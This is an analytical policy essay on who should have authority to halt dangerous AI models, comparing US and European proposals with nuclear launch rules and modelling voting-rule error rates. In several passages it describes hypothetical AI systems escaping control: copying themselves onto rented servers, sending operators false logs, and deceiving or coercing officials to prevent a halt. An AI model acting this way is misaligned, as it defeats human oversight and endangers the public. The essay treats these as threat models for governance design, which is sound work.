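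In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Its thresholds, which are close to those in the FRONTIER Act, are a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

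The major difference is that a judge in Washington would decide whether to halt a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. This is concurrence, because the government could not halt the model unless the judge agreed. A judge is also a stronger check than a cabinet officer, because the president cannot fire a judge.

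The draft would make that agreement hard to get. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators who examine the models. It would also have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running. This omission leaves the court's duties seriously unbalanced.

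Requiring a judge's agreement need not be slow, because federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours in ordinary lawsuits if the need is urgent enough. The greater delay would probably come from preparing a detailed technical case for a judge who may know little about AI and could not rely on the government's experts. Congress could reduce this delay by letting the court issue a short-term order on preliminary evidence and examine the full case later.

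Anthropic has understandable reasons to want a court involved. Days before the June order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models. Rozenshtein notes that Amodei also wanted protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Hashim thinks the draft goes too far in protecting the company. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws. According to Hashim, that part was also written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

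### Britain and the European Union

A halt ordered in the US can also take a model away from users abroad. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) cites a Reuters report that in July Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked US diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on American technology. European governments have reasons to want a say in such decisions, and have chosen different targets for their powers.

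A British amendment would give a minister power over data centres, subject to the High Court. An order to a data centre could stop every model running there, whoever developed it, so a minister who named enough sites could come close to a nationwide halt. The order would also stop unrelated services in the same buildings. In any design like this, the arrangement is concurrence if a judge must approve the order first, but if the judge only hears a challenge later, the minister has sole authority until then.

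The European Commission, the EU's executive, already has a power of this kind over general-purpose AI models. Under Article 93 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation 2024/1689, it may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model when "necessary and appropriate." It may also request safety measures if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. If a provider doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

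The Commission normally decides by a majority of its members, one from each EU country, although it can delegate some decisions. No outside body has to agree. A company can ask the EU's courts to annul a decision, but a challenge does not suspend it automatically. Before requesting a measure, officials may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, and the Commission may accept binding promises instead. This procedure looks better suited to a dispute lasting weeks than to a model spreading by the hour. The power also applies only within the EU and to one provider's model at a time.

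### Where the bills stand

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complained in October that lawmakers' proposals left it dangerously unclear who would order a halt (*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*). Each of the two House bills does name an official. The uncertainty arises more because the bills name different officials and Congress has chosen neither.

Lieu's bill was still in committee in late November, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no step for Obernolte and Trahan's bill after its referral to two House committees. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would keep stronger state laws, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that its text had not been published. If Congress does not pass the two bills before its term ends in early January, they will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

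In September the Senate blocked the AI Emergency Button Act, a bill from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, that would have required developers to install a way for humans to shut their systems down. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Giella recalls that Trump said before the elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost, though AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties might still agree.

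Congress could also impose a nationwide restriction itself. Klaassen and Frazier point to legislation from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Passing it would take far more agreement than using any of the emergency powers, and a pause in development would not necessarily shut down systems already in use.

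| Power or proposal | Who decides | Who must agree | Trigger | Scope | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | Commerce Department | Nobody | Activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction | Foreigners' access, one company per letter | Very limited |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | President | Nobody; the president consults Congress if possible | Declared emergency over a largely foreign threat | Transactions with a foreign interest | Courts; Congress can end the emergency |
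| Defense Production Act | President or department heads | Nobody | Needs of national defense | Defense priorities and allocation; no general power to halt | Courts |
| Communications Act, section 706 | President | Nobody | Proclaimed war or threat of war | Communication lines, possibly nationwide | Courts, but untested |
| AI Kill Switch Act (in committee) | Homeland security secretary | Nobody; the secretary consults two officials | A covered incident has occurred | The company concerned | Secretary, then a federal appeals court |
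| FRONTIER Act (in committee) | Commerce secretary | Nobody; the secretary consults an under secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Named developer and models | Hearing, then federal courts; orders expire |
| Anthropic's draft (under revision) | Commerce Department applies to a court | Federal judge | Imminent catastrophic risk | The model named in the petition | The judge decides before any halt |
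| EU AI Act, Article 93 (in force) | European Commission | Nobody outside the Commission | Measure is "necessary and appropriate" | One provider's model in the EU | EU courts |

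## Does the comparison hold when the order is to stop something?

Nobody can undo a nuclear launch, but the government can usually allow a halted activity to resume. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve a halted model's weights, so the company could later switch the same model back on. This difference is the main reason to doubt that the nuclear debate applies to AI.

Requiring a second person's agreement makes either order rarer, but with very different consequences. If a president wants a nuclear first strike and the second person refuses, no missiles fly, and the public is safer unless the strike was truly necessary. If an official wants to halt an AI system and the second person refuses, the system keeps running, which is fine if the official was wrong but otherwise lets the danger continue and perhaps grow. Suppose a model is copying itself onto rented servers on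 a Friday night. If one official wants to halt it and the other wants to see more evidence on Monday, there might be thousands of copies by then.

This asymmetry may be the best defense of Lieu's two positions, since both favor the mistake that is easier to recover from.

Failing to halt an AI in time can be as irreversible as a nuclear launch. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that other people and systems may already have acted on what an AI produced, so switching it off may not reverse the consequences. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. The delay while officials seek a second signature could make control impossible to regain.

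### Checks on starting AI

The best-known proposal for a nuclear-style check on AI applies to starting AI systems. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) suggested that several parties could share the "start switch" for the riskiest training runs. AI chips would process a large job only after every party had signed it cryptographically. The parties might include government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. The scheme could also cover some uses of finished models. Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and think only extreme scenarios may justify it.

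They compare it to permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons. In both cases, a missing approval prevents a dangerous activity from starting. The approvers' roles are less alike. A lock on a weapon helps ensure that an order came from someone entitled to give it, while the parties to a training run would judge whether the run was too risky. Their role would be closer to that of a vice president who had to agree to a first strike.

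Sastry and colleagues also see a problem with vetoes. Sharing control of the switch would make it harder for one reckless developer to endanger everyone, but it would give great power to each party that could block a technical advance. The parties would also need details of the training run that a company might want to keep secret.

If every party must approve an AI system before it can run, any one of them can keep it off by refusing. If the approval also has to be renewed, each party has something like sole authority to stop the system. Mark Nitzberg, the Berkeley researcher, described an extreme version to Hall, in which each data-center chip would need a message from the authorities every minute to keep working. If officials had to agree before sending the message, a disagreement would halt the AI, whereas under an ordinary halt order the AI keeps running until the order is given. A broken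 network connection could also cause an unneeded halt.

The political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons likewise compares a nuclear launch with starting AI. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), she argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She writes that the nuclear comparison has prevailed over dozens of others, from electricity to contact with extraterrestrials, and that people have paid too little attention to what it implies about command and control, safety and the idea of a new Manhattan Project.

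Gibbons's discussion of command and control compares the president with the heads of AI companies, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who can each make a consequential decision to release a model. A nuclear strike kills people directly and within minutes, while a released model does harm later, when people use it, for example, to develop a biological weapon or attack infrastructure. She cites two other experts who argue that nothing in the nuclear world resembles the public release of a technology that anyone can use and improve.

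Gibbons does think the analogy usefully draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. Her point supports a check on executives who release models, but it is less clear what it implies for officials who halt them. A homeland security secretary is also one person, but the secretary's power to halt a model is a check on the company's chief executive, and requiring several officials to agree would weaken that check. Someone who dislikes concentrated power could therefore reasonably want a single official to be able to halt AI.

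In the podcast discussion *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons. Deciding who can order a halt is part of that domestic work, even if the answer used for nuclear weapons turns out to be wrong for AI.

### The harm a halt can do

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects to the analogy because AI is a general-purpose technology. Leaving a missile in its silo interrupts nobody's work, but halting AI models would stop the ordinary tasks people use them for every day along with the dangerous ones.

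McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that a kill switch could disrupt daily operations around the world and advises organizations to plan for a shutdown. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that the simple argument for an off switch assumes people can interrupt a system without creating a greater hazard. That assumption may fail where AI supports essential services.

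If AI were halted, a hospital that uses it to summarize records and schedule operations could probably manage with telephones and paper for an afternoon, but after two weeks it might have a long backlog and some late diagnoses. A bank that relied on AI to detect fraud might have to choose between blocking legitimate payments and letting suspicious ones through. Military analysts could lose tools they use to track an adversary, who might learn of the halt from the news.

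Halting AI could disrupt the power grid. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* predicts that AI will transform how operators run the grid, and calls it reasonable to estimate that data centers will grow toward 10% of US electricity use within this decade. If a halt idled many of those data centers at once, operators could lose some of their software just as a large source of demand disappeared. They would have to cut generation quickly to keep supply and demand in balance.

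Most of the evidence for such harm comes from reasoning and scenarios, since no country has tried a nationwide halt. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) includes a scenario in which AI systems take control of energy networks and countries respond by removing AI from critical infrastructure. Public services then degrade, which fuels unrest. But the scenario's economic estimate is for blackouts in general, so it is little help in judging how much damage the removal itself would do.

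A halt would do more harm the longer it lasted and the more people depended on AI. Organizations that have used AI for years may no longer have enough staff who can do the work without it, and backup arrangements that last a day may fail after a week. A halt also becomes less reversible as it continues, because lifting the order would not revive a patient who died or a company that went bankrupt. A five-minute halt has very little in common with a nuclear launch, but a two-month halt of systems that hospitals and power companies depend on has more, though even that would be far less deadly than a nuclear strike on a city. The case for letting one official act is therefore much stronger for the first few hours than for the second month.

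A partial halt might avoid some of this damage. The AI Kill Switch Act, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the homeland security secretary to consider graduated measures when writing the rules on shutdown capability, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving the operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version. An earlier version would help only if it did not share the dangerous flaw. The government could also exempt hospitals and power companies from a nationwide halt, but this would leave AI running in some of the places where a rogue system could do the most damage.

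### Halts before and after an incident

The nuclear reformers' distinction between retaliation and first use might also apply to halting AI. A halt after an incident resembles retaliation because the danger has already appeared and delay may increase the harm. A precautionary halt, based on tests or intelligence that suggest a future danger, resembles first use because there is usually time to deliberate. Under that distinction, one official could order a halt after an incident, while a precautionary halt would need several.

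Current law and the House bills do not follow this pattern. Under current law, a single department could order the precautionary halt in June. Lieu's bill would not allow such a halt no matter how many officials agreed, and the FRONTIER Act would leave both kinds of halt to the commerce secretary.

The parallel also has serious weaknesses. Under Lieu's bill, even one harmless act of concealment would count as an incident, so an incident is not always urgent. But a precautionary halt can be extremely urgent if a model seems about to escape. Nuclear planners face a similar problem when an enemy appears ready to launch, but they can treat that case as an exception. With AI, a threat that seems imminent might be a common reason for a halt.

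Retaliation also serves a different purpose from a halt. It cannot save cities already destroyed, and much of its value lies in the threat, which may prevent an attack. A halt after an incident can stop harm that is still under way, so an hour's delay could matter more for a halt than for retaliation.

The most important weakness is that a precautionary halt may work better than a later one. Colgan and colleagues explain that a developer's own shutdown can fail once copies of the model are running on machines the developer does not control. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so the copies could be in many small, hard-to-find facilities. Some AI agents also seem able to move quickly to almost any device.

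*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down AI systems confined to data centers as relatively straightforward. Its ideas for harder cases are much more drastic, and include shutting down parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area. If officials wait for an incident before acting, they may have to choose between measures like these instead of giving a modest order to one company.

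Nuclear reformers want to make first use difficult because they think it is almost never right. There is no comparable reason to think this of precautionary halts. A better guide to how many people should have to agree is how fast the harm would grow while officials consulted, and how much the order would stop. An incident is relevant to how fast the harm would grow, but does not settle it.

### Warnings and adversaries

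Warnings of a nuclear attack can be false, but the military knows roughly what it is looking for and can check satellite data against ground radar. A nuclear explosion leaves little room for doubt. There are no comparable sensors for detecting AI systems that have escaped control. Much of the evidence would come from the AI company's own logs, and experts might disagree about whether the company had lost control.

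The evidence might also be deliberately misleading. Colgan and colleagues imagine an out-of-control hacking system that breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals, while sending its operator false logs that show nothing unusual. A second official who read the same logs would be no better informed than the first. A separate source of evidence, such as network records from the victims, would probably help more than a second official's approval.

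The adversary's options differ too. A country under nuclear attack may fire back, which is a strong reason to hesitate before a first strike. An AI system might respond to an impending halt by copying itself elsewhere, or by persuading, deceiving or coercing the people who could order the halt, as Colgan and colleagues warn. If two officials have to agree, the system can prevent the halt by influencing either of them, whereas under sole authority it has to influence the one official who holds the power. But requiring agreement would protect against an outsider who faked an incident to provoke an unneeded halt, because the outsider would have to fool both officials.

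Rival countries and companies might carry on during a halt. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported in September that the British government had rejected calls for a kill switch. The title's warning reflects a real difficulty, since halting AI in one country does not stop systems built in another. The United States could lose part of its technical lead during a long halt. This is a good reason to be careful about a halt lasting months, but competitors could not gain much from one that lasted a weekend.

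### Companies instead of missile crews

A launch order goes to trained crews under military law, while a halt order goes mainly to private companies, which have lawyers, customers and shareholders. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist, told Hall that companies lack incentive to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown hurts their competitive position and disrupts their operations.

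Companies could therefore act as additional veto points even when the law gives the decision to one official. If a developer cannot stop its model, the government may need help from a data center operator, and then from internet companies. Any of them could cause delays by going to court or by being hard to reach on a weekend. Requiring two officials to agree would add to these delays. A company can also go further than an order requires, as Anthropic did in June.

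Soldiers may also refuse some orders. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) argues that this is an important safeguard, because the independent judgment that officers and soldiers use in narrow circumstances helps militaries prevent one bad order from causing a catastrophe. That independence is reassuring when the order is to attack someone, but it could leave a dangerous machine running when the order is to stop it.

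Unlike missile crews, companies can also act without an order. Since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has been working toward "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues," according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). If those procedures work, some halts will happen before any official hears of the problem. Government authority would matter most when a company could not or would not stop its system, which is also when the company is least likely to help officials agree quickly.

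### Practice and the effect of a known power

Presidents and crews can rehearse a nuclear launch but cannot reverse a real one, whereas officials could carry out an AI halt, reverse it and learn from the experience. ControlAI proposes five-minute shutdown drills every six months, with penalties for companies that do not take part.

Such drills would show whether an order reached every company and the switches worked. They could also reveal that a hospital depended on AI without knowing it. But a five-minute drill is too short to show what would happen once backups ran out or staff fell behind. Officials who had seen several harmless drills might underestimate the damage from a two-week halt. Repeated small halts would be better evidence about how officials decide than anything in the nuclear record, but only if the halts involved real uncertainty.

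A nuclear arsenal can deter other countries even if nobody uses it. Similarly, companies that know the government can halt AI could improve their safeguards or stop a faulty model before the government does. A company that expected two officials to disagree might be more willing to take a risk. But deterrence seems a much weaker argument for sole authority here than it is for nuclear retaliation. If the threat fails, the government can still shut down the model, and the company can face fines and lawsuits. It is also unclear whether the threat of a halt would make an AI system behave better or just hide its behavior more carefully.

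A remote switch for halting AI could also attract attackers. Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals or a misaligned AI system could exploit a mechanism for disabling chips remotely, causing large financial losses and perhaps endangering people. Torges describes nuclear safeguards that offer some useful ideas here, including cryptographic checks that an order is genuine and limits on how much of a force any one compromised point can control. For AI, such limits might mean separate switches for different companies or regions, so that an attacker who captured one could not halt AI across the whole country. A genuine nationwide halt would then take more steps, even if only one official had to order it.

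## How does the number of people who must agree change the errors?

Requiring more officials to agree makes unneeded halts rarer and missed halts more common. Simple probability can show the size of each effect if we assume how often officials misjudge the danger. Nobody has measured how often they would misjudge an AI emergency, so all the inputs are illustrative. The calculations help compare rules, but they do not predict how real officials would perform.

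### From relays to committees

Some of the mathematics comes from electrical engineering. A relay is a switch that opens or closes when it receives an electrical signal. It can fail by staying open when it should close, or by closing when it should stay open. Moore and Shannon (1956), in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, proved that engineers can make a circuit as reliable as they like out of unreliable relays if they use enough of them in the right arrangement. Their method was to replace one relay with a network of identical ones, as Drăgoi, Cowell and colleagues explain in *How Reliable are Compositions of Series and Parallel Networks Compared with Hammocks?*

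A halt that every official must approve works like relays in series, which pass a current only if all of them close, so one faulty relay can block the current. A halt that any official can order works like relays in parallel, which pass a current if any one of them closes.

In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), the economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz applied similar reasoning to organizations that accept or reject projects. They assumed that members share the same goals but sometimes reject good projects or approve bad ones. If the proposed project is to halt an AI, rejecting a good project means missing a needed halt, and approving a bad one means making an unneeded halt.

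### Three officials and four rules

Suppose that *n* officials consider a halt and that it goes ahead if at least *k* of them agree. If each favors it with probability *p*, and one official's mistake makes another's no more likely, then:

P(halt) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* officials out of *n*. The formula adds the chances that exactly *k*, *k* + 1, and so on up to all *n* officials agree. It has to be calculated once for when the danger is real and once for when it isn't, because officials should be more likely to favor a halt when the danger is real.

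Suppose three officials each independently favor a halt with probability 0.8 when it is needed and 0.1 when it is not, and at least two must agree to order one. When a halt is needed, exactly two favor it with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, and all three do with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. The halt therefore happens with probability 0.896 and is missed with probability 0.104. When a halt is not needed, it happens anyway with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

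| Rule | Chance of a missed halt when one is needed | Chance of an unneeded halt when none is needed |
|---|---|---|
| One official decides | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| All three must agree | 0.488 | 0.001 |
| Two of three must agree | 0.104 | 0.028 |
| Any one of three can act | 0.008 | 0.271 |

Requiring all three officials to agree nearly eliminates unneeded halts but misses almost half of the real emergencies. Letting any one of them order a halt nearly eliminates missed emergencies but causes many unneeded halts. Requiring two of the three to agree produces fewer errors of both kinds than having one official decide alone, because two officials who are right can outvote one who is wrong.

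Many of the nuclear proposals would add only one person to the decision. If two officials must agree to a halt, the chance of an unneeded halt falls from 0.1 to 0.01, while the chance of a missed halt rises from 0.2 to 0.36. Requiring a second official therefore prevents most unneeded halts, but the increase in missed halts is a serious drawback if halts are often necessary.

The advantage of a majority vote depends on each official being right more often than not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that the jury theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 makes this assumption. If the officials were timid, a vote would miss more emergencies than a single official would. For example, if each favored a needed halt only 40% of the time, one official would miss 60% of real emergencies and a two-of-three vote would miss 65%.

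More elaborate arrangements can reduce both errors further. For example, four officials could form two pairs, and a halt would go ahead if both members of either pair agreed. The chance of a missed halt would be (1 − 0.8²)² ≈ 0.13, and the chance of an unneeded halt would be 1 − (1 − 0.1²)² ≈ 0.02. This arrangement applies Moore and Shannon's idea about relays to people.

Replacing each official in that arrangement with another group of four would take 16 people and reduce the errors to about 0.06 and 0.0008. Near-perfect decisions would take many more people. Sah and Stiglitz point out that the Moore–Shannon result requires infinitely many components, and Sah (1991) adds that this implies an infinite cost. The limit is tighter for an emergency halt, because even four qualified people may be hard to find on a Friday night.

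### When any one of many can act

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, examine the rule in the table's last row. They imagine several well-meaning people who can each take an action that affects everyone. Even if most of them see that the action is a bad idea, the one who misjudges it most badly is likely to go ahead. The chance that at least one of *N* people acts by mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is the general formula with *k* = 1.

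In their example, the action is moderately harmful, and each person has about a 16% chance of mistaking it for a good one. With four people, the chance that somebody acts is about 50%. The same would happen if ten agencies could each order an AI halt. If each had a 10% chance of responding to a false alarm, the chance of an unneeded halt would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

The curse also works in reverse when everyone has a veto, because the person who most underestimates the need to act can block action. If all ten agencies had to agree, a needed halt would go ahead only about 11% of the time (0.8^10). Bostrom and colleagues give the UN Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution, as a real example.

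They think the curse is milder for actions that people can undo, which would include most halts. The curse would still waste effort, and it could lead one department to halt a model while another tried to restart it.

One proposed remedy for a group's bias toward acting is a majority vote. Another is for each person to act only if the case looks much stronger than someone deciding alone would require. A third is to give the decision to one person, even if that person is chosen arbitrarily, such as the tallest. This removes the group's bias but doesn't correct that person's own mistakes. The argument therefore favors giving one official sole authority rather than letting many officials each order a halt, but it doesn't favor sole authority over a majority vote.

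Bostrom and colleagues concede that people who acted alone have often done good, and mention Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, uses this concession to argue against them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that if people are generally too reluctant to act, the curse may partly cancel that reluctance. The same could be true of halts. If three timid officials each independently favored a needed halt only 40% of the time, letting any one of them order it would reduce the chance of missing it from 60%, the figure for one official alone, to about 22%.

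### Putting a price on each mistake

The best rule depends on more than the error rates, because one mistake may do much more harm than the other. A missed halt could be the more harmful mistake if it lets a model spread beyond anyone's control. The share of alarms that are real also matters, since officials who see mostly false alarms have more chances to order an unneeded halt.

Suppose one alarm in ten is real. Let an unneeded halt cost 1 unit and a missed halt cost *C* units. The average cost per alarm is then 0.1 × *C* × the chance of a missed halt, plus 0.9 × the chance of an unneeded one:

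- One official: 0.0200C + 0.0900
- All three must agree: 0.0488C + 0.0009
- Two of three must agree: 0.0104C + 0.0252
- Any one of three can act: 0.0008C + 0.2439

Relying on one official leads to less expected harm than requiring unanimity when 0.0200*C* + 0.0900 is less than 0.0488*C* + 0.0009. This is true when *C* is greater than about 3.1, meaning that a missed halt does more than about 3.1 times as much harm as an unneeded one.

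Letting any one of three officials act has a lower expected loss than the two-of-three rule only if 0.0096*C* exceeds 0.2187, which means *C* is above about 22.8. The two-of-three rule has the lowest expected loss of the four rules when *C* is between about 0.63 and 22.8, and unanimity has the lowest below that. A single official never has the lowest in this example, because the two-of-three rule makes fewer errors of both kinds. The case for a single official over a majority therefore has to rest on something else, such as speed.

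These thresholds depend heavily on the share of alarms that are real. If half were real, the figures of 3.1 and 22.8 would fall to about 0.34 and 2.5. If only one in a hundred were real, they would rise to about 34 and 251. This fits a general result, proved by Sah and Stiglitz, that a committee should require more agreement when more of the proposals it sees are bad.

The number of officials who should have to agree also depends on the size of the halt. Suppose missing a danger would cost $50 billion, needlessly halting one model would cost $1 billion, and a needless nationwide halt would cost $25 billion. For the single model, the ratio of the cost of a missed danger to that of a needless halt is 50, which favors letting any one official act. For the nationwide halt the ratio is only 2, which favors requiring two of three officials to agree, and even requiring all three is better than letting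 one act alone. A law could reasonably require more agreement for larger halts, even if the danger were the same.

The same reasoning supports a strict rule for nuclear first use if, as most reformers believe, a first strike is very rarely needed and a needless one is far worse than failing to strike when it is needed. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) recommends strict rules for decisions to deploy something risky and looser ones for flagging anomalies. Starting a dangerous AI system is like deploying something risky, while halting one seems closer to responding to an anomaly.

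### The price of delay

The calculations so far assume that every rule takes the same time. Suppose officials have a 5% chance each hour of losing the ability to stop the system, perhaps because it might copy itself elsewhere. The chance that they can still stop it after six hours is 0.95^6, or about 0.735. If they spend those six hours gathering agreement, they have about a 26% chance of losing that ability before they act.

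Delay can wipe out the advantage of a majority. Without delay, the two-of-three rule has a 0.896 chance of producing a needed halt. After a six-hour delay, the chance of a halt that works is 0.896 × 0.735 ≈ 0.66, so the officials miss 34% of real emergencies. One official who acts at once misses 20%. The majority misses fewer emergencies than the single official only if it takes less than about 2.2 hours longer to act.

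A two-of-three majority would still order fewer unneeded halts than one official, so the choice again depends on how much worse a missed halt is than an unneeded one. With a six-hour delay and one real alarm in ten, one official does better than the majority once a missed halt is about 4.6 times as bad as an unneeded one. The threshold at which one official does better than unanimity falls from 3.1 to about 2.1.

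The hourly risk is the most uncertain number in this calculation. At 0.5% an hour, waiting six hours for a second opinion would carry a total risk of about 3%, which most people would probably accept. At 20% an hour, the total would be about 74%. Actual decision times could also be far shorter or longer than six hours.

The delay depends on how officials consult one another. Sah and Stiglitz distinguish committees, whose members evaluate a proposal at the same time, from hierarchies, in which each level sees it only after the level below has approved it. If three officials each need two hours, a committee could finish in two hours, while an order that passed through a hierarchy would take six.

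A hierarchy would also be slowest when the danger was real, though it would save officials' time on false alarms. With the example's probabilities, the first official would stop nine out of ten false alarms, so a false alarm would need only 1.11 reviews on average. A real alarm would need 2.44, because officials would usually pass it to the next level.

Even a committee can lose time talking. If five members each needed ten minutes to explain their views, the explanations would take 50 minutes on a conference call that everyone could join. By Sah and Stiglitz's formula, they would take 200 minutes if each member had to speak to each colleague separately.

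### One briefing, one boss

*Brick-wall lattice paths and applications (2018)* notes that Moore and Shannon assumed their relays failed independently. Officials' errors are less likely to be independent, because officials may read the same intelligence report, rely on the same engineers or share the same fear of looking foolish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that voters' errors can be correlated even if the voters never talk to each other, because the same evidence misleads all of them. Separating officials therefore doesn't make their judgments independent.

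Suppose the three officials follow a common briefing half the time and judge independently the other half. When they follow the briefing, all three favor a halt with probability 0.8 if it is needed and 0.1 if it is not, just as one official would. Each rule's error rate is then halfway between its rate with independent officials and a single official's rate.

| Rule | Missed halt, independent | Missed halt, often one briefing | Unneeded halt, independent | Unneeded halt, often one briefing |
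|---|---|---|---|---|
| One official decides | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| All three must agree | 0.488 | 0.344 | 0.001 | 0.051 |
| Two of three must agree | 0.104 | 0.152 | 0.028 | 0.064 |
| Any one of three can act | 0.008 | 0.104 | 0.271 | 0.186 |

Requiring unanimity loses most of its value against unneeded halts, which become about 50 times more common than with independent officials. Letting any one official order a halt also protects much less against missed halts. If the officials always followed the same briefing, every rule would have the same error rates as a single official, and the extra people would only add delay.

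Adding more officials would not solve this. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved that as a jury with shared evidence grows, the chance that its majority is right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. If a company's logs failed to show the danger in one out of five real emergencies, even a very large committee that relied on those logs would miss about one in five.

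Li and Hai measured shared errors in 28 AI language models, which cast 174,384 votes on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. On a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, the correlation between openly available models from different families averaged about 0.6. By their formula, if every judge were right 80% of the time and the correlation were 0.6, a majority vote would be wrong about 14% of the time even with an unlimited number of judges, compared with 20% for one judge. Officials' errors might be more or less correlated than those of AI models, but the results suggest that an official who consults a second chatbot may not get an independent opinion.

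The same experiment suggests that choosing a threshold based on the relative harm of each mistake may matter more than measuring the correlation exactly. Li and Hai compared ordinary majority voting with thresholds chosen this way. About 82% of the improvement came from accounting for relative harm, and the remaining 18% came from also modeling the shared errors.

A common boss can make officials agree for reasons unrelated to the evidence. The homeland security secretary, the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence all serve the president. If the president clearly wanted a halt, all three might favor it even if the danger were slight, and if the president opposed one, all three might hesitate in a real emergency. Requiring all three signatures would then guard against mistakes little better than requiring one. Even a federal judge, whom the president cannot fire, could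 repeat the officials' mistake if the government supplied all the evidence.

The voting rule may also change how officials vote. Juries often need more agreement to convict because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* describes a paradox that Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer found in 1998, in which raising the requirement to unanimity can make wrongful convictions more likely. A juror's vote then matters only if everyone else votes to convict, so a doubtful juror may assume that the others have good reasons and go along with them.

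The same could happen under a unanimous halt rule. Suppose one official sees no danger, but reasons that their vote will matter only if both of the others favor a halt. If one alarm in ten is real, the odds of real danger when the other two favor a halt are (1/9) × (0.8/0.1)² × (0.2/0.9) ≈ 1.6 to 1. The official might sensibly agree to the halt despite seeing no danger. But if all three reasoned this way, they could approve a halt that none of them thought necessary.

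## What are the dangers of leaving a halt to one official?

The US government ordered a halt of frontier models for the first time in June 2026. The order legally needed only one department's decision, came within about a day of the first warning, and gave almost no reasons. Sole authority has other dangers that this case did not test. The official might refuse to halt a dangerous system, or might be absent, ill or deceived when a decision is needed.

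### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as sharing one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

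Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 that week and found a way past some of its safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on June 11 during a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy also told Bessent he worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. According to Axios, at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

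Anthropic says that around 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, officials gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m., after several tense calls, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required a license before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States, and warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

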